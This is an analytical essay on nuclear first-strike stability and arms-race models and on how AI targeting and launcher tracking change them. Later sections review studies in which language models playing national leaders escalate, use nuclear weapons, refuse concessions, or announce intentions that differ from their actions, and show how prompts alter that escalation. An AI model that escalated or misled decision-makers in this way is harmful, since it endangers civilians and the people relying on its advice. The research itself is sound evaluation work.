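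Schelling had derived a similar threshold from a different model, in which peace is worth 1 to each side, simultaneous attack is worth 0, a successful surprise attack is worth h, and being its victim is worth −h. Each side has some probability P of attacking when it has no good reason to, perhaps through irrationality or accident. If surprise succeeds with probability Q, peace is stable only when each side's P is below 1 − Qh. If a player values a successful surprise attack as highly as peace, h is 1. Substituting the two values of π from the launcher example for Q then gives limits on P of 64 and 18 per cent, which are almost the same as before and differ only because of the cost of the strike.

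Schelling concluded from this that a government that cannot change its rival's P should want its own chance of achieving surprise to stay below (1 − P)/h, since above that level both sides end up attacking. With P at 20 per cent and h at 1, the limit is 0.80, and a tracker with a q of 0.99 would just exceed it. He thought the government should even be willing to visibly reduce its own capacity for surprise, or pay to improve the rival's alert system. He compared the two states to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

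A tracking system may also lead the state whose launchers it follows to strike first, even though that state has the worse technology. Suppose that state expects to lose 80 if it strikes first and 100 if it waits and is attacked. Its critical risk is 80 per cent. If the tracker would allow an attacker to destroy its nuclear force as well, the loss from waiting and being attacked might rise to 160, and its critical risk would fall to 50 per cent.

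Ellsberg found the same effect in a proposal to put American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. A surprise attack could destroy most of them, so they would add little to the damage the Soviet Union would suffer if it struck first. They seemed mildly useful by that measure alone, but they would also add a great deal to an American first strike. Soviet leaders would therefore have more to lose by waiting and more reason to expect an attack. Their greater readiness to strike could then make Americans more nervous.

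Fallible warning systems can produce a spiral of fear, and Schelling also worked out when it would die away. Suppose each side's probability of attacking rises by some fraction of any rise in the other's. The spiral dies away if the product of the two fractions, p, is less than one, and the original disturbance is then multiplied by 1/(1 − p). If both fractions are 0.5, the disturbance grows by a third, and if both are 0.9, it grows more than fivefold. These fractions reflect procedures and people more than weapons, so institutional factors can enter the mathematics through them.

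Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, doubted that fear and first-strike advantages were enough to make a crisis unstable. He studied games in which striking first has an advantage and yet nobody does it. He identified four general conditions that together guarantee that nobody strikes, and argued that the usual analysis focuses too narrowly on first-strike advantages. His point matters for the launcher example because real governments have choices besides striking and waiting, and a frightened one can concede the territory.

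Stability also depends on the number of nuclear powers. *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell 2009, first published in 1990) shows that a crisis among M superpowers is completely stable if the critical risk is above (M − 1)/M. This threshold is one half for two powers and two-thirds for three. If Powell's other conditions held, the critical risk of 65 per cent at a q of 0.95 would be high enough for two powers but slightly too low for three.

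### True and reported capability

The formulas use a single q, but a government's decision involves at least two values. The true q determines what happens after a strike, and the q that an agency reports determines whether leaders order one. Suppose the prize is worth 50 and the agency running the tracker reports a q of 0.99 when the true value is 0.95. Leaders would calculate an expected gain of about 22 from attacking, when the actual expected result is a loss of about 47. An error of four percentage points would make the attack look worthwhile, even if the rest of their reasoning was correct.

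Ordinary testing would have trouble catching the error. A system with a true q of 0.95 would pass 20 trials in a row 36 per cent of the time. The chance of an unbroken run would fall below 5 per cent only at 59 trials, and those trials would have to resemble a war against a rival that hides its methods. The agency has a reason to report the higher figure if its budget depends on the programme's success. A separate testing office has less to gain from that figure, so the choice of who writes the estimate may matter as much as the algorithm.

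The US Air Force has found a much larger gap between an AI system's confidence and its performance. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, reports that an experimental target-recognition program did well under perfect conditions and very badly after a small change. Military Times dates the test to 2021 and reports that the program was roughly 25 per cent accurate in real conditions, while its confidence was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong". Recognising a target is only one part of destroying a launcher, so these figures are not values of q. If they were, the reported chance of destroying all 20 launchers would be 12 per cent and the true chance about one in a trillion. The Air Force did discover the problem, which counts in favour of its testing.

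Leaders can also misread an honest estimate. Davis criticised the charts that military staffs typically prepare, which compare the percentage of enemy targets that a first strike and a second strike would destroy. Leaders have more reason to ask how many weapons would be left to hit their own country. With q at 0.95, a staff officer could truthfully say either that the strike would destroy 95 per cent of the launchers on average or that there was a 64 per cent chance of at least one surviving.

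The rival acts on its own estimate of q. An agency may publicly exaggerate its tracker's performance to win money from a legislature. Even if its own leaders know better and do not intend to attack, the rival may believe the claim and lower its own threshold for striking first. An analysis that uses the true q for both governments would miss this danger.

### One model behind every launcher

The formula π = q^20 assumes that each launcher's chance of escape is independent of the others'. This assumption fails if all the tracking relies on one model or one data feed, because a single flaw could then let every launcher escape.

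Shared flaws can make an attack look better or worse. If a system works perfectly 95 per cent of the time and fails completely the other 5 per cent, each launcher still faces a 0.95 chance of destruction, but the chance of destroying all 20 rises from 0.36, when their fates were independent, to 0.95. V* drops from 182 to about 6. But when the system fails, it leaves all 20 launchers rather than one or two, so D should be much larger.

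The more likely mistake is to leave the shared flaw out of the estimate. Suppose trials show a q of 0.99 because the data feed worked during the trials. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival can fool the whole system with a trick it has saved for wartime, π is about 0.57, not 0.82. V* is then 76, more than three times the figure leaders would see.

Errors in shared data can go undetected, as a recent American campaign showed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes AI-assisted targeting that drew on ageing databases, and a strike on a school after the military missed a note identifying the building. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the campaign, and that mechanisms for human review were underfunded. A second algorithm reading the same old record would probably have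 missed the error too, but a separate source might have revealed it. Some targeting experts now hope that automated checks against public services such as Google Maps will flag anomalies for a person to examine.

### What budgets change

Budgets set several quantities that the example took as fixed. A state with 20 launchers could respond to better tracking by buying more launchers. If q rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the state would need 102 launchers to bring π back down to 0.36, and few states could quickly pay for the extra 82. The state could also bring π back to 0.36 by making its existing launchers hard enough to find that q returns to 0.95.

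RAND's version of the calculation supports putting concealment and protection ahead of numbers. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared how a side would fare if it struck first with how it would fare if it waited and risked an attack. They found no undue instability in American and Soviet forces at the time. They also found that weapon types and basing affected stability more than the total number of weapons did, and that cuts in numbers alone might reduce stability.

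The effect of decoys depends on the attacker's budget. Suppose the defender adds 20 decoys that the attacker cannot tell from launchers, and the attacker has only 39 weapons for the 40 targets. It must leave one target alone, which half the time will be a real launcher. Even with q at 0.99, π falls to 0.41 and V* rises to 147. With 38 weapons, π is about 0.20 and V* is 407. The attacker could restore its position by buying one or two more weapons, so the effect lasts only if its budget is slow to change or already committed. The defender's missile force may also prefer to spend its money on real launchers, because they come with crews and commands.

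Schelling saw budgets as a possible source of stability. In his missile calculation, when both sides had larger forces, an attacker had to build several times as many missiles as its rival owned. If both sides had already bought as many as they could afford, neither could pay for that advantage. Software could weaken this protection by improving q, which raises the value of every weapon an attacker already has. But the sensors and communications needed for a high q still cost money, so budgets can limit them too.

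### Direction, sensitivity and the probability of war

Some of these results don't depend on the invented values. Whenever D and I are positive, a higher q lowers the prize needed to justify an attack, and a greater fear of attack lowers it further. Analysts can also use the models to find which estimates deserve the most work. With 20 launchers, a one per cent change in q changes π by about 20 per cent, so the tracking figure deserves more work than the cost of the strike.

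The effect on the probability of war in general is less clear. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) models the incentive to strike first as depending on the other side's second-strike capability and on what each side expects the other to do. In that model, nuclear instability dramatically reduces the probability of conventional war, which is the stability-instability paradox in reverse. AI tracking could therefore make a nuclear strike more tempting in a crisis while making governments less willing to start a crisis. Powell's analysis of missile defence gives a reason to expect the opposite in some cases. He found that a state with partial protection would press its interests harder, which could raise the risk of a nuclear attack on it even if it judged its defences correctly. A government with a good launcher tracker might do the same.

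Analysts also have to choose a model before calculating the incentive to strike first. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) sorts crises by the strength of the incentive to use nuclear weapons first and by how far leaders can control escalation. It argues that each of four models of escalation fits only some crises. According to *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), standard brinkmanship models give the balance of military strength almost no role, largely by assumption. An analyst who used one to study AI could find that better weapons have no effect simply because the model does not account for them.

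None of these calculations gives a probability of war. Estimating one would require knowing how often crises occur, how much each government values the prize, how strongly it fears attack and whether it decides by comparing expected values. Davis thought that models of first-strike decisions could not be empirically validated. When he and his colleagues worked through plausible routes to a first strike, most involved desperation and fatalism more than calculation. He expected leaders in a crisis to switch erratically between best cases, worst cases and averages, so a leader might choose to attack after comparing the worst case for waiting with the best case for attacking.

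Ellsberg called his framework "a machine for asking useful questions" and said it could not provide answers. He still thought it better than what policymakers tended to use. He complained that they would reject abstract models as too simple and then make decisions with much cruder ones they had never written down.

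## Testing predictions with wargames, surveys and language models

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so there are no cases to check a model against. Researchers instead put people, or software that imitates them, into invented crises and record their choices. These studies mostly test how beliefs about a capability affect decisions, because researchers can tell participants what the capability is. They offer much less evidence on whether armed forces would buy a system or it would work.

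### Threats backed by an automatic launch system

The Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, came closer than most systems to letting a machine decide on nuclear war. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once switched on, it used sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. Perimeter was only partly automatic, because that official still had to act.

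A system like this can help to ensure retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a government could also use one to make threats more believable while it seized territory. A leader who threatens a nuclear-armed rival may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would invite retaliation. That risk doesn't affect a computer's response unless someone programs the computer to consider it, so a leader who switches the system on gives up the ability to back down.

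Participants in the experiments read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or attack aircraft against his forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In the second, he says that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignores this warning, but he keeps the final decision. In the third, an AI system will launch a nuclear weapon automatically if NATO ignores the warning. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether they would support ignoring it.

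The first survey, in September 2023, covered 800 British citizens. The share who thought nuclear use was likely rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Participants rated nuclear use about 12 percentage points more likely, and an accidental launch 13 points more likely, when a computer would decide than when Putin would. Twenty per cent strongly opposed crossing the line when a computer would decide, compared with 11 per cent when Putin would.

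The wording may have exaggerated these differences by stressing that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but its extra effect on their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 the survey company YouGov put the second wording to 117 members of the British parliament. On average they estimated the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 per cent if Putin made the decision and 39.1 per cent if a computer did, which is not a meaningful difference. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line in the automated case. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates for a machine, or may have thought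 that an unprecedented automatic system would help them justify to voters a decision to back down. An analysis that treated Britain as a single actor would miss the second explanation.

These results suggest a reason to automate that Horowitz's argument about second-strike confidence does not cover. Even a government that is sure it could retaliate might want a more frightening threat. However, the evidence is weakest for the people closest to power. The scenario also leaves out a serious obstacle, since it says that British and American intelligence have confirmed that the system is on. A real rival might doubt that, which would weaken the threat. And the experiments do not cover the Russian officers who would have to build the system and accept their own loss of control.

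Explicit threats also had a drawback for Russia, because they made the British public more willing to raise defence spending significantly, whether or not the launch was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz note that new spending takes time to produce forces, while a threat can work at once. A leader who cares mainly about the present crisis may therefore ignore the arms build-up that follows.

### Human players

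A survey records one person's answer to a fixed scenario, whereas players in a wargame argue with teammates, make a move and then face its consequences. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that much of a game's value comes from showing how and why players reach a decision. Organisers can ask players about their reasoning afterwards. They can also see which intelligence a team ignored, or whether discussion made the team more aggressive.

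Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and two colleagues designed a wargame about hacking nuclear command systems. Military officers, officials and academics from around the world played it in groups. Some groups received a cyber exploit, a way to attack the opponent's nuclear command network. Schwartz and Horowitz report that many of these groups used the exploit, and that in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

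Players were told that the extent and duration of the exploit's effects were unclear. Schneider writes in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that they ignored this uncertainty because the exploit seemed to offer a way out of a crisis with no good options. Players with little nuclear expertise were more likely to use it and to attack the enemy's arsenal. Players made the same kind of error as leaders who accept an inflated figure for a launcher tracker, although the exploit was not AI. Schneider's result also suggests that the danger depends partly on whether nuclear specialists take part in a government's decisions.

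New technology does not always make players more aggressive. In wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, national-security professionals responded more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. His games concern conventional clashes, so they are better evidence about how a crisis starts than about how a nuclear war would start.

The CSIS wargames found no significant effect of a rival's AI on players' opening choices, but suggested that AI might change which targets states pick. A commander would want to disrupt an opponent's algorithms without blinding the opponent so thoroughly that a system like Perimeter took over. That would require intelligence on where the rival uses AI. Players can read this on a briefing card, but a real government would have to collect it.

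Researchers have also compared language models with human players in wargames. In an early comparison, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), teams drawn from 107 national-security experts played the US National Security Council in a fictional crisis set in 2026. An American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and a hypothetical AI-enabled weapon was available. The teams recommended rules of engagement to the president. The researchers then had language models simulate the teams, sometimes including their discussions, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

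A game at George Mason University in December 2023 produced the opposite result. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human council and an AI council each responded to growing Chinese pressure on Taiwan. The humans repeatedly escalated and signalled that they would confront China directly, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. The institute also reported problems with the AI's reliability and called for more games. One game is weak evidence, but it counts against treating aggression as a fixed trait of language models.

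### Language models as leaders

Experts are expensive and hard to gather for wargames, while a language model can play hundreds of games in a few hours. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early study using this approach. It tested five models that are now several generations old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions.

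In each game, eight copies of one model governed eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios. Every model escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, but nuclear attacks made up about seven per cent of GPT-4-Base's actions.

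Military capacity rose steadily for every model in every scenario, even though the agents could disarm and would have gained political stability and soft power by doing so. Rivera and colleagues interpret this as arms-race behaviour. But in an arms race each side normally builds in response to the other, and a steady rise could also come from a model that tends to build up its forces whatever the other agents do.

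In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. In each game, two models played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement, and both models moved at the same time.

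The models used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets in the disputed area, in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

All-out nuclear attack occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately, and only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear action and the game's accident rule raised it to the maximum. Under this rule, each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

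GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won 75 per cent of its games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175, a level of nuclear signalling, to 900, beyond a threat of strategic attack, on a scale that ended at 1,000. Payne concludes that a model which looks restrained in one test may be dangerous in another. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effects of the two, and he says that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in all the findings.

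A much larger study dispensed with the game. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put multiple-choice questions to eight models:

- from American developers, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick
- from Chinese developers, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3

International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The rest covered arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping another state's nuclear programme. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

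In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The choice of acting state affected the combined share more than sentences that stressed a threat to national survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike. Across all models, it was 31 per cent when North Korea was the acting state and 10 per cent when the United States was. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ too.

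The answers often changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could receive advice that the same system would contradict if asked again.

Nuclear use made up under 2 per cent of answers but occurred in 95 per cent of Payne's games, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts single answers and the second counts whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the models, the deadlines, the exchange of threats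 and the rules of the game.

An analyst also cannot infer arms-race stability from behaviour in a crisis. In the benchmark's escalation scenarios, Claude was among the least forceful models, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. When the researchers added a "none of the above" option to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, each time proposing cooperation with conditions. So some of the apparent refusals may reflect the short list of choices.

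Simpler games make it easier to see which condition changes the result. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), players repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ends the game. Two OpenAI models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played four versions of the game, 20 times per version, for a total of 320 games.

| Version | Games that ended in war |
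|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send public messages | 42.5% |

War was less common when players could exchange messages, which supports the common belief that communication reduces fear. The effect of a third player is harder to interpret. If two players who attack independently produce war in 65 per cent of games, adding a third who attacks at the same rate would raise that to 79 per cent, even if nobody became more afraid. The comparison is rough, because players attacked simultaneously more often than they would have if their choices were independent, but most of the increase could come from having one more player who might attack.

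The payoffs also favour war. Players learned that the best outcome was to attack an opponent who did nothing, with mutual peace second. In Schelling's model, this makes h, the value of a successful surprise attack, greater than the value of peace. This ordering does not fit a nuclear strike on a rival with a secure second-strike capability. Chupilkin presents the method as a way to probe theories and generate hypotheses, and does not claim that the percentages apply to real states.

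### Escalation from the model or from the game

Panda and Reddie attribute the models' aggression to their training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and few authors have written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war after limited use. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and their private doubts seldom appear in the training data. Rivera and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation and said it still needed testing.

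League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, offer a different explanation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. They gave language models a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The models found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear war followed. This suggests that the assigned goal caused the escalation. But they ran each version only a few times, and their models could propose any move, while Payne's chose from a list.

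Payne's rules partly support this explanation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but neither side could win by conceding. The models' refusal to concede may therefore reflect the scoring as well as their training.

League and Dawson propose running one fixed version of a model through one scenario a few hundred times, while varying whether it chooses its own goal and whether it is given a menu of options. More runs would make the results more precise but would not correct a model's built-in bias, which they compare to a butcher's thumb on a scale. Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened.

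Panda and Reddie make the more basic objection that games between models provide evidence about models, not about the people who would still make the decisions in a nuclear war. League and Dawson reply that people and AI will probably make future decisions together, so the AI's behaviour matters too. If they are right, the most relevant experiment would compare human teams given a model's advice with teams given none, since a game between two models cannot show whether a president would take such advice.

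### Test conditions and responsible use

These results may not hold even for AI systems, if an armed force has configured them carefully. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) objects that some critics rely on tests that are not close enough to responsible use. It warns that exaggerated fear could slow useful adoption, but also criticizes companies that oversell their products.

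The objection rests on an experiment by Elbaum and Panter (2025). In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, they repeated the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training that they expected to be hard to restrain. They varied its temperature, which controls how random its output is, and added short text to its instructions. The scores are averages per nation over ten games.

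| Condition | Escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Model first writes about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Model first writes about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

The model no longer launched nuclear attacks when instructed to look for a way to de-escalate. This instruction worked much better than a short summary of research on escalation, which reduced the score by only 8 per cent. All the versions still escalated to some extent.

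Elbaum and Panter infer that calls to restrict these models are premature. But if fewer than 50 added words can halve the score, a user with different aims could probably raise it just as easily. The study did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, and a headquarters that found the restrained advice unhelpful might remove the instruction. The instruction's effect therefore depends on who controls the settings and what they want.

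Rivera and colleagues had already accepted that different prompts or training could make their agents safer or more dangerous. They wanted to show how off-the-shelf models behave, and they expected real users to supply goals and historical background as well. They added that people can remove a model's safety training fairly easily. Payne would reply that a model that is restrained in one setting may not stay restrained under a deadline. Jensen and colleagues accept that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the models they tested, and conclude that someone should test each such system independently. The Council on Foreign Relations also wants the Pentagon to build its own evaluation staff. The two sides disagree about how alarming the early results are, but both would require evidence from the system in use, which Elbaum and Panter's small model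 does not provide either.

### The institutions missing from the experiments

Most of these studies let one person or one model stand for a whole state. Some include a trace of an institution.

| Study | Who decides for a state | Institutional features |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and Horowitz | Citizens or MPs, answering alone | Legislators in one sample |
| Schneider's hacking game | Groups of experts | Discussion and mixed expertise |
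| Lamparth and colleagues | Teams, or a model simulating them | A council that advises a president |
| Rivera and colleagues | One model per nation | A stated form of government |
| Payne | One model per leader | A leader's biography, and accidents |
| Jensen and colleagues | One model giving advice | An official's opinion in some scenarios |
| Chupilkin | One model per player | None |

None of the four language-model simulations at the bottom of the table includes a player who controls the budget, a legislature that can refuse funding or a second armed service that wants it. Payne's game has no advisers, even though one leader in the prompt "values consultation with advisors".

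Leaving these roles out could make escalation look too likely. In the game by Rivera and colleagues, actions take effect without delay, so a nation can enlarge its forces during a two-week crisis. A real government would need several years of funding, taken from something else. A single player can also move from a threat to an attack without persuading a cabinet or an ally. Payne's accident rule, which represents miscommunication, unauthorised action and technical failure, can only make an action more severe. Failures in real organisations sometimes make an action less severe, as when an officer ignores an order or withholds an alarm.

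Simulations that leave out institutions could also hide dangers. In Schelling's analysis, a committee could produce a spiral of fear even without a faulty warning system, but a single decision-maker could not. Most simulated leaders also receive an accurate summary of events, while real leaders depend on officials who decide what to pass on. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased results contributed to the nuclear scare of 1983. A game that gave both leaders accurate information could not reproduce that failure.

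In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), human players representing NATO members faced an AI-run Russia in an Arctic crisis. Each turn, the AI weighed Russia's strategic priorities, institutional influences and limits on escalation before producing a national decision. The game went further than most in accounting for institutions, but it included them only as factors in a single player's decision. Modelling a navy that hides a failed test from its president would require making the navy a separate player with its own information.

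Researchers could add such players one at a time. They could add a finance ministry with a fixed spending ceiling to test whether the military build-up found by Rivera and colleagues continues when each increase takes money from another programme and the new forces arrive several turns later. If the build-up stopped, that would mean the original result depended heavily on weapons being free and instant. If researchers then let each armed service claim at least its previous year's budget, spending might continue even after a rival disarmed.

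Adding an intelligence agency to Schneider's game would test whether the risk of losing funding biases its estimates. In one version, the player who estimates how well the exploit works would lose funding if the leader cancelled it. In another, an independent testing office would make the estimate. A planning staff could also choose which options reach the leader, to test whether that selection encourages escalation. In Payne's simulation, where accidents make actions more escalatory than the leader intended, adding a launch officer who could question orders would allow them to be less escalatory too.

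An experiment that compares a simulated committee with a single leader should let both deliberate at equal length. Otherwise, the committee might look calming only because it generates more text. Elbaum and Panter reduced escalation by 28 per cent by having the model write about risks before acting, with no adviser present. The committee members should also not all be copies of one model, because copies would share its biases.

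Suppose a single leader goes to war in 65 per cent of games and a committee does so in 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference, researchers would need about 170 games with the leader and another 170 with the committee. Language models could play that many in a few days, which human teams could not do. Researchers could use the simulations to find the role that changes the result most, then use their limited time with experts to test that one.

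## Modelling an arms race, with and without the budget process

The build-up in the game by Rivera and colleagues could have been a reaction or a habit, and the same is true of real military spending. If two governments build military AI because each fears the other, restraint by one should slow the other, but it will have no effect if their budgets grow by habit. In the best-known mathematical model of an arms race, each side reacts to the other. Researchers who tried to fit the model to real budgets found that they had to account for habit as well.

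### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who also worked on the mathematics of weather. According to Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, he began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His arms-race model follows the level of arms in two countries, x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

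dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's arms grow, and k measures how strongly the country reacts to each unit of its rival's arms. Richardson called a fatigue, and it measures how much the country's existing arms slow further growth. He called the constant g grievance, and it covers everything that would make the country arm even if its rival had no weapons. In the second equation, l, b and h are the corresponding constants for the second country.

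Suppose a and b are both 0.3, and g and h are both 1. If k and l are 0.2, both countries settle at 10 units of arms. At that level, reaction adds 2 units a year to each arsenal and grievance adds 1, while fatigue removes 3. If k and l are 0.4, reaction adds 4 units a year at 10 units of arms, so both arsenals keep growing. The table shows each country's arms if both start from zero.

| Reaction (k and l) | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Eventually |
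|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 17 | 64 | 191 | No limit |

When all four numbers are positive, the arsenals settle if ab > kl. If the first country permanently acquires one extra unit, the second eventually adds l/b units in response, and the first then wants (k/a)(l/b) more. This exchange dies away only if (k/a)(l/b) is less than one, which is the same as ab > kl. Schelling's spiral of fear dies away under a similar condition.

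Because only the products matter, a country that reacts weakly can offset one that reacts strongly. If k rises to 0.6 but l falls to 0.1, the two countries settle at 30 and about 13. Smith notes that three countries may be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable. For example, if three countries each react at 0.2 to both of the others, their total reaction is 0.4 and all three arsenals grow without limit, though any two of the countries alone would settle at 10. A model of American and Chinese arms that leaves out Russia could therefore give the wrong answer even if its numbers for the two countries were right.

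In these equations, stability means only that the arsenals stop growing. They may stop at a very high level. For example, if k and l are 0.29, both arsenals settle at 100. The equations also don't include a decision to attack. Richardson suggested that runaway growth could lead to war, but Smith points out that in principle it could lead to bankruptcy instead. Richardson described the equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

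He also left the meaning of the terms open. Smith notes that a and b can be read as fatigue, as the speed at which a country moves towards the level of arms it wants, or as bureaucratic inertia. The mathematics is the same, but the policy advice can differ. If a measures fatigue, a higher value calms the race. If it measures speed, a reform that lets a ministry buy weapons twice as fast doubles a, k and g. When both countries in the first example make that reform, they still settle at 10, but in half the time.

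### When a build-up can prevent war

Richardson treated more arms as the problem in his equations, but Schelling's missile calculation showed that larger arsenals can make a first strike harder. The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito built a formal model on a similar idea and argued that some arms races lead to peace and some disarmament leads to war.

For example, suppose each of two states needs five surviving launchers to deter an attack, and an attacker can destroy each launcher with probability 0.9. A state with 20 launchers would have two left on average, and a state with 100 would have ten. If an arms race took both states from 20 launchers to 100, each would gain a force that could deter an attack, and a treaty that returned them to 20 would remove that deterrent.

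In *Arms Races and War Initiation* (1986), Mayer objected that Intriligator and Brito's results rested on questionable assumptions about when a government would launch a nuclear attack, what would deter it and what a nuclear war would be like. Intriligator and Brito replied in *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model* (1986) that the results of any theoretical model "depend entirely on its assumptions". This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means the model alone cannot establish whether a particular build-up is safe.

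In *Arming and Arms Races*, the political scientist James Fearon (2011) models an arms race in which governments choose whether to arm, weapons accumulate and either side can attack at any time. He found that earlier models lacked at least one of these features. In his simplest version, two identical states decide in each period whether to build one unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has done and decides whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender.

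If the states are patient enough and value each other's territory enough to pay for weapons, they build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. If an attacker needs m times as many arms as the defender to win, each state stops at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(m − 1). Each builds one unit if an attacker needs three times as many arms, two if it needs twice as many, three if it needs 1.5 times as many, and eleven if it needs only 10 per cent more. If an equal force is enough to win, both states keep building for ever, but neither attacks.

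The stopping point also depends on how much a state can build before its rival notices. Suppose an attacker needs 1.5 times as many arms as its rival and could secretly add four units instead of one. By the same reasoning, each state would need nine units to be safe instead of three. Secret building therefore raises the number of arms each side needs, even if neither becomes more hostile.

Limited budgets have opposite effects in the two models. In Richardson's equations, the burden of arms slows a race. In a richer version of Fearon's model, where more arms raise the chance of victory gradually, a high enough cost of building to a safe level makes both states prefer to fight at the outset, with an even chance of winning. This is more likely when the technology favours attack and when the states care more about gaining territory.

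Fearon also studied rivals that differ in their aims or in how fast they build. If one state wants only security and the other wants territory, each is unsure whether the other will build, and the expansionist state attacks if it builds and its rival does not. His results suggest that war would still be fairly unlikely. If one state builds faster, both may build steadily at first, so the risk of war appears later in the race.

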